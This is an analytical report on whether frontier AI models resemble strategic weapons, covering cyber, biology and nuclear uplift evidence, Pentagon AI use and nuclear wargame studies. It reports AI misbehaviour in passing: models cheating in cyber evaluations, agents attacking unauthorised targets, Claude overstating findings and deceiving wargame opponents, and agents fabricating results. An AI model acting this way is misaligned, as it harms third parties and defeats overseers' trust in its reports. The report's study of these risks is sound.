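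Cheating on a treaty on AI models would be hard to catch. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz admit that no comparable measurement exists for AI, because researchers can't yet read a model's dangerous abilities or intentions from its weights. They also cite the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. Software is easier to hide than a laboratory, so a treaty on models would probably have to start with conduct that other countries can observe.

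Some tests have to be secret, which is the best answer to the complaint about secrecy. To judge a model's advice on warhead design, a tester has to know the right answer, which is classified, so offices with cleared staff may be the only ones that can do the work. That justifies keeping the questions and the model's answers secret, but not the number of tests, the general method or whether the model passed. It also doesn't justify secrecy about faults such as bias or leaked personal data, which outsiders can examine without learning any secrets.

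AI agents caused several security incidents in 2026. People who favour restraint can cite these incidents as proof that developers are deploying systems they don't control, while people who favour weapon-style controls can cite them as proof that the state needs to guard such systems.

### Findings that would weaken the case

If the argument about race pressure is right, safety work should shrink as rivalry grows. Companies and defence ministries could record how many weeks they test each model before using it, and how many known faults they leave unfixed. If testing held steady or increased during the tensest periods, that would weaken the argument. Good evidence that China was secretly racing while it called for cooperation would weaken the misperception argument in particular, because American suspicion would then have been accurate.

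A government could settle some of the dispute about secrecy by giving the same model to a cleared team and to independent researchers, then counting the serious faults each found. If the cleared team found nearly everything the outsiders did, and its agency fixed the faults as promptly as a company under public pressure, outside scrutiny would matter less than EPIC and others believe.

To test whether the fear of sabotage is justified, one team could plant backdoors in some copies of a commercial model and challenge a second team to find them. If the second team reliably found kinds of backdoor it hadn't practised on, armed forces would have much less reason to insist on knowing where every piece of training data came from.

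## How far models help with cyberattacks, biological threats and nuclear design

The case for treating frontier models like strategic weapons is mostly about future systems. But if today's models already helped attackers a great deal, governments would have a reason to restrict them whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. The useful measure is uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. A good test therefore needs a comparison group that works without the model, and many of the best-known results come from tests that didn't have one.

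The precautions needed also depend on who gets the help. A model that turned a novice into a competent virologist would create a new attacker, whereas one that saved a state's weapons scientists six months would speed up an existing programme.

### Attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks are the easiest attacks to test, because a model can carry one out from start to finish on a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, called cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

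Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a multi-step cyber test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It also succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks that test a single skill, which no model could complete before April 2025.

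By May a newer version had finished the range in six of ten attempts, and a second range in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend. The estimates for long tasks are uncertain because only six tasks in the set take eight hours or more, and AISI has timed few people on them.

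The ranges are also easier than real networks because nobody defends them and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. At a 30% success rate, an attacker with five tries has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵), but on a defended network the first failure might alert somebody. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so evaluators need to check carefully how a model got a high score.

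Anthropic, a private company, decided who could use Mythos Preview. It suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release and involved a coalition of large technology companies instead, Quinn reported. People disagreed about whether the danger was real, but governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and AISI got early access. The classified process that Trump ordered in June was meant to measure such abilities.

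Withholding one model doesn't keep its cyberattack abilities scarce for long. In July CAISI (2026), the US government's civilian testing centre, published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights. On the cyber range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the range once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly older open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

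### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in a model it was still testing. It released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September with its first Critical rating. A model qualifies for this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given a general goal.

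OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the rating. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a set of standard tools, but no hints. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. In a separate test, Astra went from limited access to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI gave no times for human teams on the same targets, so the results show that the model can do the work but not how much time or money it would save an attacker.

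Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, compared it with an earlier model, though not with people. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and its predecessor solved 34. Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts, however, reported success against hardened software. The most likely explanation is that the testers chose different targets and allowed different amounts of effort; OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents.

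Astra's 100% score on a public test of exploiting known browser flaws deserves less weight, because on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one from its training. On a private version built from flaws disclosed after its training, it still did much better than its predecessor and found two previously unknown flaws.

A weapon also has to hit its intended target. In one of AISI's cyber tests in 2026, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A cyber command that used such an agent would risk attacking companies in a neutral country or in its own.

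### A real campaign and a broken record

The best-documented use by a state was reported in November 2025, when Anthropic said that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

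Anthropic couldn't know how the same group would have done without the model. State hackers were breaking into companies long before language models existed, so the model probably helped mainly by saving labour, which let a small team attack many more targets at once. For a skilled state, that may be the most important kind of uplift.

AI agents also saved labour in the factoring records of September 2026. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude 16 days later. The agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines.

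Weis said that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys. The standard formula for the work required by the best known method supports this, since a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. But most websites use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which by the same formula take about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit number. The record is bad news for old equipment and for secrets encrypted years ago with short keys. It doesn't threaten modern encryption, because the agents made a known method cheaper to run but didn't find a better one.

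### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Any model that finds software flaws can also help fix them. OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it found, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on how good the models are.

Suppose a program has *n* exploitable flaws. The attacker's model and the defender's model each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The chance that the attacker still has at least one flaw to use is

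1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))^*n*

With 20 flaws, this is about 85% if *q* is 0.1 and over 99% if *q* is 0.5. It falls back to 85% at 0.9 and then to 18% at 0.99. On these assumptions, better models help attackers at first and defenders later, once both sides find almost every flaw.

If attackers and defenders use the same model, they will tend to find the same software flaws, which helps the defenders. But a fix does nothing until somebody installs it, and hospitals and small firms often install fixes months late. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably right that defenders with good access to their own systems can gain an advantage, but that doesn't help an organisation that has nobody to run the model.

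### Biology

Biological weapons could kill far more people than any cyberattack to date, and the evidence that models help novices make them is much weaker.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the best controlled study, which ran in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks. The core tasks stood in for the work needed to make a virus from scratch. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

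*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of novices with models (four people) completed the biology tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (five people). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The trial did find some evidence that models helped. The group with models did better on 16 of 17 narrower measures, and a statistical analysis estimated, for each task, a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect on completion. It would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, instead of about 76, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%. The result makes a huge effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models over eight weeks, but a moderate effect is still possible.

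The trial may be most useful as a check on written tests. One of its organisers notes in METR (2026) that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Anyone judging by that score alone would have expected novices with such a model to do far better in the lab than they did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with models did much better than novices with only the internet, and even beat experts. A model can evidently supply the knowledge, but people still need practice to carry out the work, and they have to notice what went wrong before they can ask about it.

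Models have improved since that summer. OpenAI rates Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, which means it might give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. Astra got 56% of 322 virology troubleshooting questions entirely right, while 36 experts had averaged 22%. On questions about errors in common published laboratory procedures, it scored 41%, below the 54% needed to place in the top fifth of 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary and says further laboratory studies might change it. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out such a risk. Because both companies were responding to risks they couldn't rule out, their ratings don't prove that a model has helped anyone build a weapon.

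### Experts and state programmes

A trial of novices provides almost no evidence about how much a model would help a state programme, which already has trained staff and good laboratories. Such a programme would want help designing something new.

OpenAI reserves its Critical rating in biology for a model that could give an expert that kind of help or do all the work itself. It tests whether the model can predict how protein and virus variants behave, using results from real experiments. Astra missed the threshold on all four current tests. On one it scored 0.528, compared with its predecessor's 0.529 and a threshold of 0.600. On another it scored 0.40, up from its predecessor's 0.30 but below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds itself, after surveying outside experts for most of them, and acknowledges that setting them is difficult.

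SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, found more improvement. Versions of Astra were the first models in its tests to design plausible new proteins within the limits on time and computing. One also gave the first answer to get full marks on a test of evading the checks that companies make on synthetic DNA orders, though SecureBio's experts doubted it would work well in practice. In another test, agents had to rebuild specialist biological AI tools from published papers. The tools Astra rebuilt reached 83% of the originals' performance, up from 69% for its predecessor. If agents can rebuild a tool from its description, keeping the original private provides less protection.

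Public evidence is lacking on what trained people can do with a model's help in laboratory work. An experiment that Los Alamos planned with OpenAI in 2024 was meant to supply some of it. Mark Myshatyn, the laboratory's AI architect, mentioned Los Alamos's chemical and biological safety work with OpenAI in a 2025 talk (Myshatyn (2025), in *Government Agents*), but there are no confirmed public results from the experiment. A summary wouldn't have to reveal anything dangerous. Without one, the public debate depends on studies of novices and tests that use written questions.

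Even strong uplift wouldn't raise the risk of an attack as much as it raised novices' performance in the lab. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found novices doing five times as well with models. They expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, secrecy and intent. A doubled risk of a pandemic would still be terrible. Defence against biological attacks is also slower than in software, because a company can send out a patch in a day, while a vaccine takes months to develop and make.

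### Fusion capsules and weapons physics

The public demonstrations closest to nuclear weapons design concern fusion energy. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers heat and crush a capsule a few millimetres across until the hydrogen inside fuses. Livermore's National Ignition Facility does this with 192 laser beams.

A thermonuclear weapon also compresses and heats fusion fuel, so weapons scientists need to know many of the same things, such as how materials behave under extreme pressure and how radiation moves through them. The Defense Post's *California Nuclear Lab Automates Research With AI and Supercomputing* describes the fusion experiments as mimicking conditions in a nuclear blast without a detonation. The two kinds of work also share equipment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Breaking the ICE* describes a project that planned to design fusion capsules on El Capitan, the weapons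 programme's supercomputer.

Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, built a team of agents for this job, known as MADA. Most of them work at Livermore. The system works in a loop:

1. A person states a goal in ordinary language.
2. Agents set up simulations of the capsule and run them on a supercomputer.
3. About 3,000 results train a fast emulator, a smaller AI model that predicts what the full simulation would show.
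4. An agent tries 20 designs on the emulator, looks at the resulting plots, and decides which 20 to try next.

The early designs failed to ignite, but by the ninth round all 20 were above the ignition threshold, according to the emulator. Shachar and colleagues report no comparison with a human designer, and they write that a more traditional optimisation method would also have succeeded. The agents added convenience and some ability to explain their choices.

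Los Alamos compared AI agents with Bayesian optimisation, the standard method, in *URSA* (Grosskopf, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2025). The agents, which ran on OpenAI models, had to adapt an idea from a published paper about one kind of capsule to a different laser arrangement. They found a nearly optimal design in fewer than ten simulations. Bayesian optimisation needed 47 in its best run from a small starting sample, and 65 from a larger one.

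That is an impressive saving when a single detailed simulation can take days. However, the comparison somewhat favored the agents, because they had read the paper and the standard method started with no knowledge of the physics. It also didn't include a human fusion scientist, who would have read the paper too. The simulation was simple, treating the capsule as a perfect sphere, and nobody built the resulting design.

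Both designs are very far from a weapon. The URSA agents' target was 10¹⁷ neutrons. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, so reaching the target would release roughly 0.28 megajoules, the energy in about 70 grams of TNT. The laser pulse that drives the capsule carries 1.8 megajoules, more than six times as much. The lasers fill a building, so a bomb can't carry them. It needs a fission explosion to start the fusion, and that requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no model can supply.

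Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) describes the URSA agents as open-source software. The secrets worth guarding are the weapons codes that agents might run and the test data that shows whether those codes are right. A state with both could get real help from a system like URSA, but a novice would have no such codes or data to use with it.

Unreliability also limits what models can do. Grosskopf and colleagues list fabricated experimental results among URSA's failures, and warn that one fabrication early in a long task can spoil everything after it. They also say that building such agents creates security risks, but not building them risks falling behind.

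Los Alamos and Nvidia have trained a language model called Prospero on 1.3 million fusion documents, according to *When AI meets fusion* (Gibson, 2026). Radha Bahukutumbi, the physicist leading the training, wants to run a new physical experiment designed by Prospero and then ask the model to improve on the result. Bahukutumbi chose fusion partly because the results would be relevant to the laboratory's national security mission.

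### A flight test vehicle

The NNSA's most concrete AI product so far is Aires Tide, a test cone about 11 feet tall that measures the heat and vibration a warhead would experience on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) announced in June that the laboratories had used the Venado and El Capitan supercomputers to develop it 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing would allow, and had dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful tests.

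Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) gives more detail and slightly different numbers. Work that would normally take about two years took five months, which is closer to a fivefold speedup than a sevenfold one. AI tools helped design the vehicle's internal shape, place its sensors and handle heat and stress. Engineers then 3D-printed the structure in less than six days. The vehicle is a demonstrator with no planned production, and the test Sandia describes used a half-size model.

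Neither account distinguishes the savings due to AI from those due to the printer, or specifies how much of the AI was language models. A fair test would have one team print a vehicle designed with ordinary software. The accounts are still good evidence that AI, together with new manufacturing methods, can help a state that already has nuclear weapons work faster, but they offer no evidence about a country or group without them.

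### Spotting nuclear misuse

The NNSA also works to keep the public from getting nuclear help from AI models. It began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024. In August 2025 the agency and the company announced a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude into harmless and worrying ones. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could use without seeing the secrets behind them.

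They tested the classifier on made-up conversations to protect user data and classified information. It caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The test used just over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's overall accuracy figure of 96.2% implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying and only about 80 were harmless.

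Almost all real conversations are harmless, which makes it much harder to flag the worrying ones accurately. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is worrying and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A test on 80 prompts with no false alarms can't rule out that error rate. In a million conversations, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Anthropic did find false alarms once the classifier was running, when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system that reads several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

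These figures measure how well the classifier recognises a question, not whether Claude's answers would help someone build a bomb. The NNSA's findings on the latter are not public. The agency isn't a disinterested judge, since Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it was also looking for ways to use Claude in top secret environments. It is still the right body to do the testing, because the correct answers are classified.

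### Which domain comes closest

Of the three domains, cyberattacks are by far the one where models most resemble weapons. It is the only domain where a model has done most of the work of a real attack, and where the newest models have beaten the security of well-protected products without human guidance. Models let states run more operations with the same staff, and they let people with modest skills give an agent a goal and let it attempt the attack.

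Cyberattacks are still a fairly weak class of weapon. NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack on Ukraine that spread around the world, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, and one nuclear warhead on one city would do far worse. Owners can usually restore a damaged network within weeks. People who want controls don't yet have a good argument for putting these models in the same category as missiles, but because the models also help defenders, they do have one for giving defenders the strongest models first, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview.

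AISI is already building cyber ranges with active defences. To measure how much the newest models favour attackers, it could add human defenders and run each attack with the model given to neither side, to the attackers only, to the defenders only, and to both. If attackers won much more often when both sides had the model than when neither did, the case for tight control would be considerably stronger.

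In nuclear design, models so far help the states that need help least. The weapons laboratories could measure this help by giving two teams of designers the details of an old device but not its test result. One team would use agents and the usual codes, and the other only the codes. The laboratories could then publish how much sooner and more accurately the first team predicted the result, without revealing anything about the device.

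Biology most urgently needs new measurements, because the possible harm is greatest there and the best evidence is more than a year old. Researchers should repeat the laboratory trial with current models and several hundred people in each group, and add a second trial for trained biologists, using harmless organisms. A large effect among novices would justify much stricter limits on who can use the most capable models for biology, even if nobody had yet attempted an attack.

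## How models perform in military planning and crisis decisions

A model's military advice is harder to judge than its hacking, where testers can tell within hours whether a cyber agent has broken into a network. Nobody can fight the same war again with a different plan to compare the outcomes.

Armed forces can use a model to do office work, summarise intelligence, propose targets or decide whether to use force. Mistakes generally become more serious in that order, and there is less time to catch them. The evidence on office work consists mostly of user counts, while the evidence on decisions to use force comes almost entirely from simulations, because no government is known to let a language model make such decisions.

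### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having far more warheads and the other a much larger army.

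Each turn went like this:

1. The model assessed the situation, including how far it could believe its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move and then privately chose one, which could be different.
4. The game revealed both sides' moves at once and usually gave territory to whichever side had escalated further.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, nine were nuclear threats and limited strikes, and the last was a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received descriptions of the options but not their numerical ranks. A nuclear move carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised it by up to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident was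 told the escalation was unintended.

A country won by gaining enough territory, or by being ahead when time ran out. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | All games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
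| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 promised restraint, kept its promises, and lost territory to its opponents. With a deadline, the highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from deploying nuclear weapons near the front to threatening the enemy's cities. In one 20-turn game, it held back until turn 19 and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. An accident escalated those strikes to all-out nuclear war, and an accident also caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, within four turns. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them.

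In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. Claude was also deceptive. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in most of its nuclear moves it went further than it had said it would.

### What a simulated crisis can show

The tournament shows that a model's restraint in one setting doesn't guarantee restraint in another. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have judged it too timid, and would have been unprepared for its escalation in games with one. Payne suspects that safety training made the model very reluctant to escalate but didn't prohibit it from doing so, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

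The evidence that the deadline caused the change is weaker. If deadlines made no difference, and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games, all six would land in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but the deadline games also had different stories. In one, both leaders learned from the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they learned that their government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each story both with and without a time limit would separate them at little expense.

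The rules also favour escalation. A country that launched an all-out nuclear attack alone could win the game, and the result counted as mutual destruction only if both countries launched on the same turn. Refusing to make concessions is therefore partly good play. But the rules don't fully explain the models' behaviour, which varied widely under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished in seven.

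The finding that 95% of games included tactical nuclear use is probably somewhat too high, because it counts every move from the first limited strike upwards. Two of the higher rungs on the escalation ladder are only threats against cities.

The biggest gap is the lack of human players. People can also be reckless in a game, since nobody really dies. Having a few dozen officers play under the same rules would show how much of the aggression comes from the models rather than from the game. Even then, the result would apply to models acting as leaders, whereas a president could ignore a model that only gives advice.

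Two older studies had similar results. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in invented conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models in both studies are long obsolete, and those in the 2026 tournament are no longer the newest.

### Asking the same question five times

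*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested advice more directly. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each are about arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and how to stop another country from building them. Unlike in the tournament, the decision-makers are real countries.

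Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In a crisis they could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The benchmark measures what a model tends to recommend and how consistently, and does not score answers as right or wrong.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its crisis answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8% of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% (Zhipu's GLM). Aggression in a crisis didn't predict a model's other advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, never recommended nuclear use, but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most of the others.

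To test the effect of wording, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. GPT-5.2 also responded to pressure in the tournament, but much more strongly.

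Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. They chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Countries have different nuclear doctrines, and a good adviser would take them into account, so the gap isn't necessarily bias.

The most important finding for a headquarters is how often a model's answers to the same prompt differed. All five of a model's answers matched on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another.

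Some of this variation comes from deliberate choices in the test setup. The researchers used a setting that makes the models sample from several plausible answers, and they shuffled the options each time. A model with a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear option on each try has about a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵). An officer who asks once sees only one answer and doesn't know what the others would have been. Asking repeatedly and showing the spread of answers would be safer. Making the model more consistent wouldn't by itself make it safer, because Gemini, the most consistent model in a crisis, also recommended nuclear use most often.

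Nuclear use occurred in under 2% of answers but in 95% of the tournament's games, partly because each game contains many decisions. With two players and an average of about 16 turns, even a 2% chance per decision would produce nuclear use in nearly half of all games (1 − 0.98³²). The tournament's rules and more alarming scenarios probably explain much of the remaining difference.

The benchmark has its own artificial features. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original options didn't allow. The benchmark also lacks a human comparison, so it isn't clear whether five officers, or one officer on five different days, would agree more often than the models did.

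### Office work on GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million service members, civilians and contractors access to commercial models. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three may handle sensitive information only if it is unclassified. Claude is not available on the site because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

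Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July. In September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave the same figure for everyone who had ever used the site and said that about half a million people used it nearly every day (Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). The same week, another official said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two officials' figures can't both be right unless they were counting different things or Mazol's was out of date.

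Most known uses are paperwork. Staff use ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy and logistics, and can build reusable tools for jobs such as filling in travel forms. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how officials have also used the site to write reports to Congress. This saves time, but Congress uses those reports to check on the Pentagon, so the harm from an unnoticed mistake could outweigh the time saved.

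Daily use by half a million people is reasonable evidence that the models help, because busy people don't often return to a tool that wastes their time, although their superiors have been urging them to use it. If each person saved 15 minutes a day, the Pentagon would gain the equivalent of about 15,600 full-time staff, but that gain would disappear if they or their readers spent as long correcting errors. No confirmed public measurement exists of the time saved or the time spent on corrections.

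The department also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. Cameron Stanley, who heads what is now the Super Intelligence Office, worries about having enough computing power and wants to match the size of the model to the job. A travel form, for example, is very unlikely to require the most capable model in the world.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence and data from many separate systems and helps commanders find and choose targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones.

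Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of the growth came after the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A programme of record has its own long-term budget, which makes it harder to cancel but easier for Congress to examine. Whether officials met the deadline is unconfirmed. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

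Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 42 minutes for each target, so the pace alone doesn't prove that people approved targets carelessly. Judging how careful they were would require knowing how many people checked the targets and how many targets they rejected.

The figure also doesn't measure accuracy. If 2% of those targets were mistakes, US forces would have hit about seven wrong targets a day. A system that finds targets twice as fast with the same error rate makes mistakes twice as fast. The number of strikes depends on aircraft and bombs as well as software, so nobody can tell from the total how many there would have been without Maven.

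It is even harder to say what language models contributed. Maven began with image recognition, years before ChatGPT, and much of its value comes from putting data in one place. Language models were almost certainly doing some classified work in 2026, because in September the Pentagon was still moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But using a model to summarise reports on a classified network is very different from using one to suggest bombing targets.

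Stanley was more critical of the Pentagon's logistics. He thinks the Pentagon is very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting supply data back to the factories, which it would need to do for a war lasting 90 or 180 days. Jeffrey Ding would expect this sort of organisational problem, and a better model wouldn't solve it if the suppliers' data never reached the system.

### People and software make plans

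The US Air Force has compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH, which began in 2025. Companies and an Air Force team built tools to suggest courses of action, and battle managers worked on similar problems. In an early round, the software produced plans in about ten seconds, but a general involved in the work warned that not all of them were workable. After a later round, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically sound, compared with 48% of the plans from people, who took about 19 minutes.

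This Air Force comparison is the best public evidence that machines can help with military planning. However, it compared the best tool with people in general, and the best of several competitors will usually look better than a typical one. A commander also needs only one sound plan. If a human team offers three, each with an independent 48% chance of being sound, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. Someone still has to check the plans to find a sound one. If a machine produces 30 plans in ten seconds and an officer spends a minute checking each, the process takes about half an hour.

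The tools were built for one narrow job, so their results don't show how well a general-purpose model would do. The judges also scored the plans without testing them against an enemy.

| Work | Evidence of benefit | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | Fairly good: about half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day | Time saved after correcting mistakes |
| Intelligence summaries | Limited: officials praise Maven for combining data | What the summaries miss or invent |
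| Target proposals and planning | Good for speed, promising for quality in short exercises | Accuracy in war, and results against a capable enemy |
| Decisions to use force | None | How models affect the people who decide |

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the latest confirmed version dates from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

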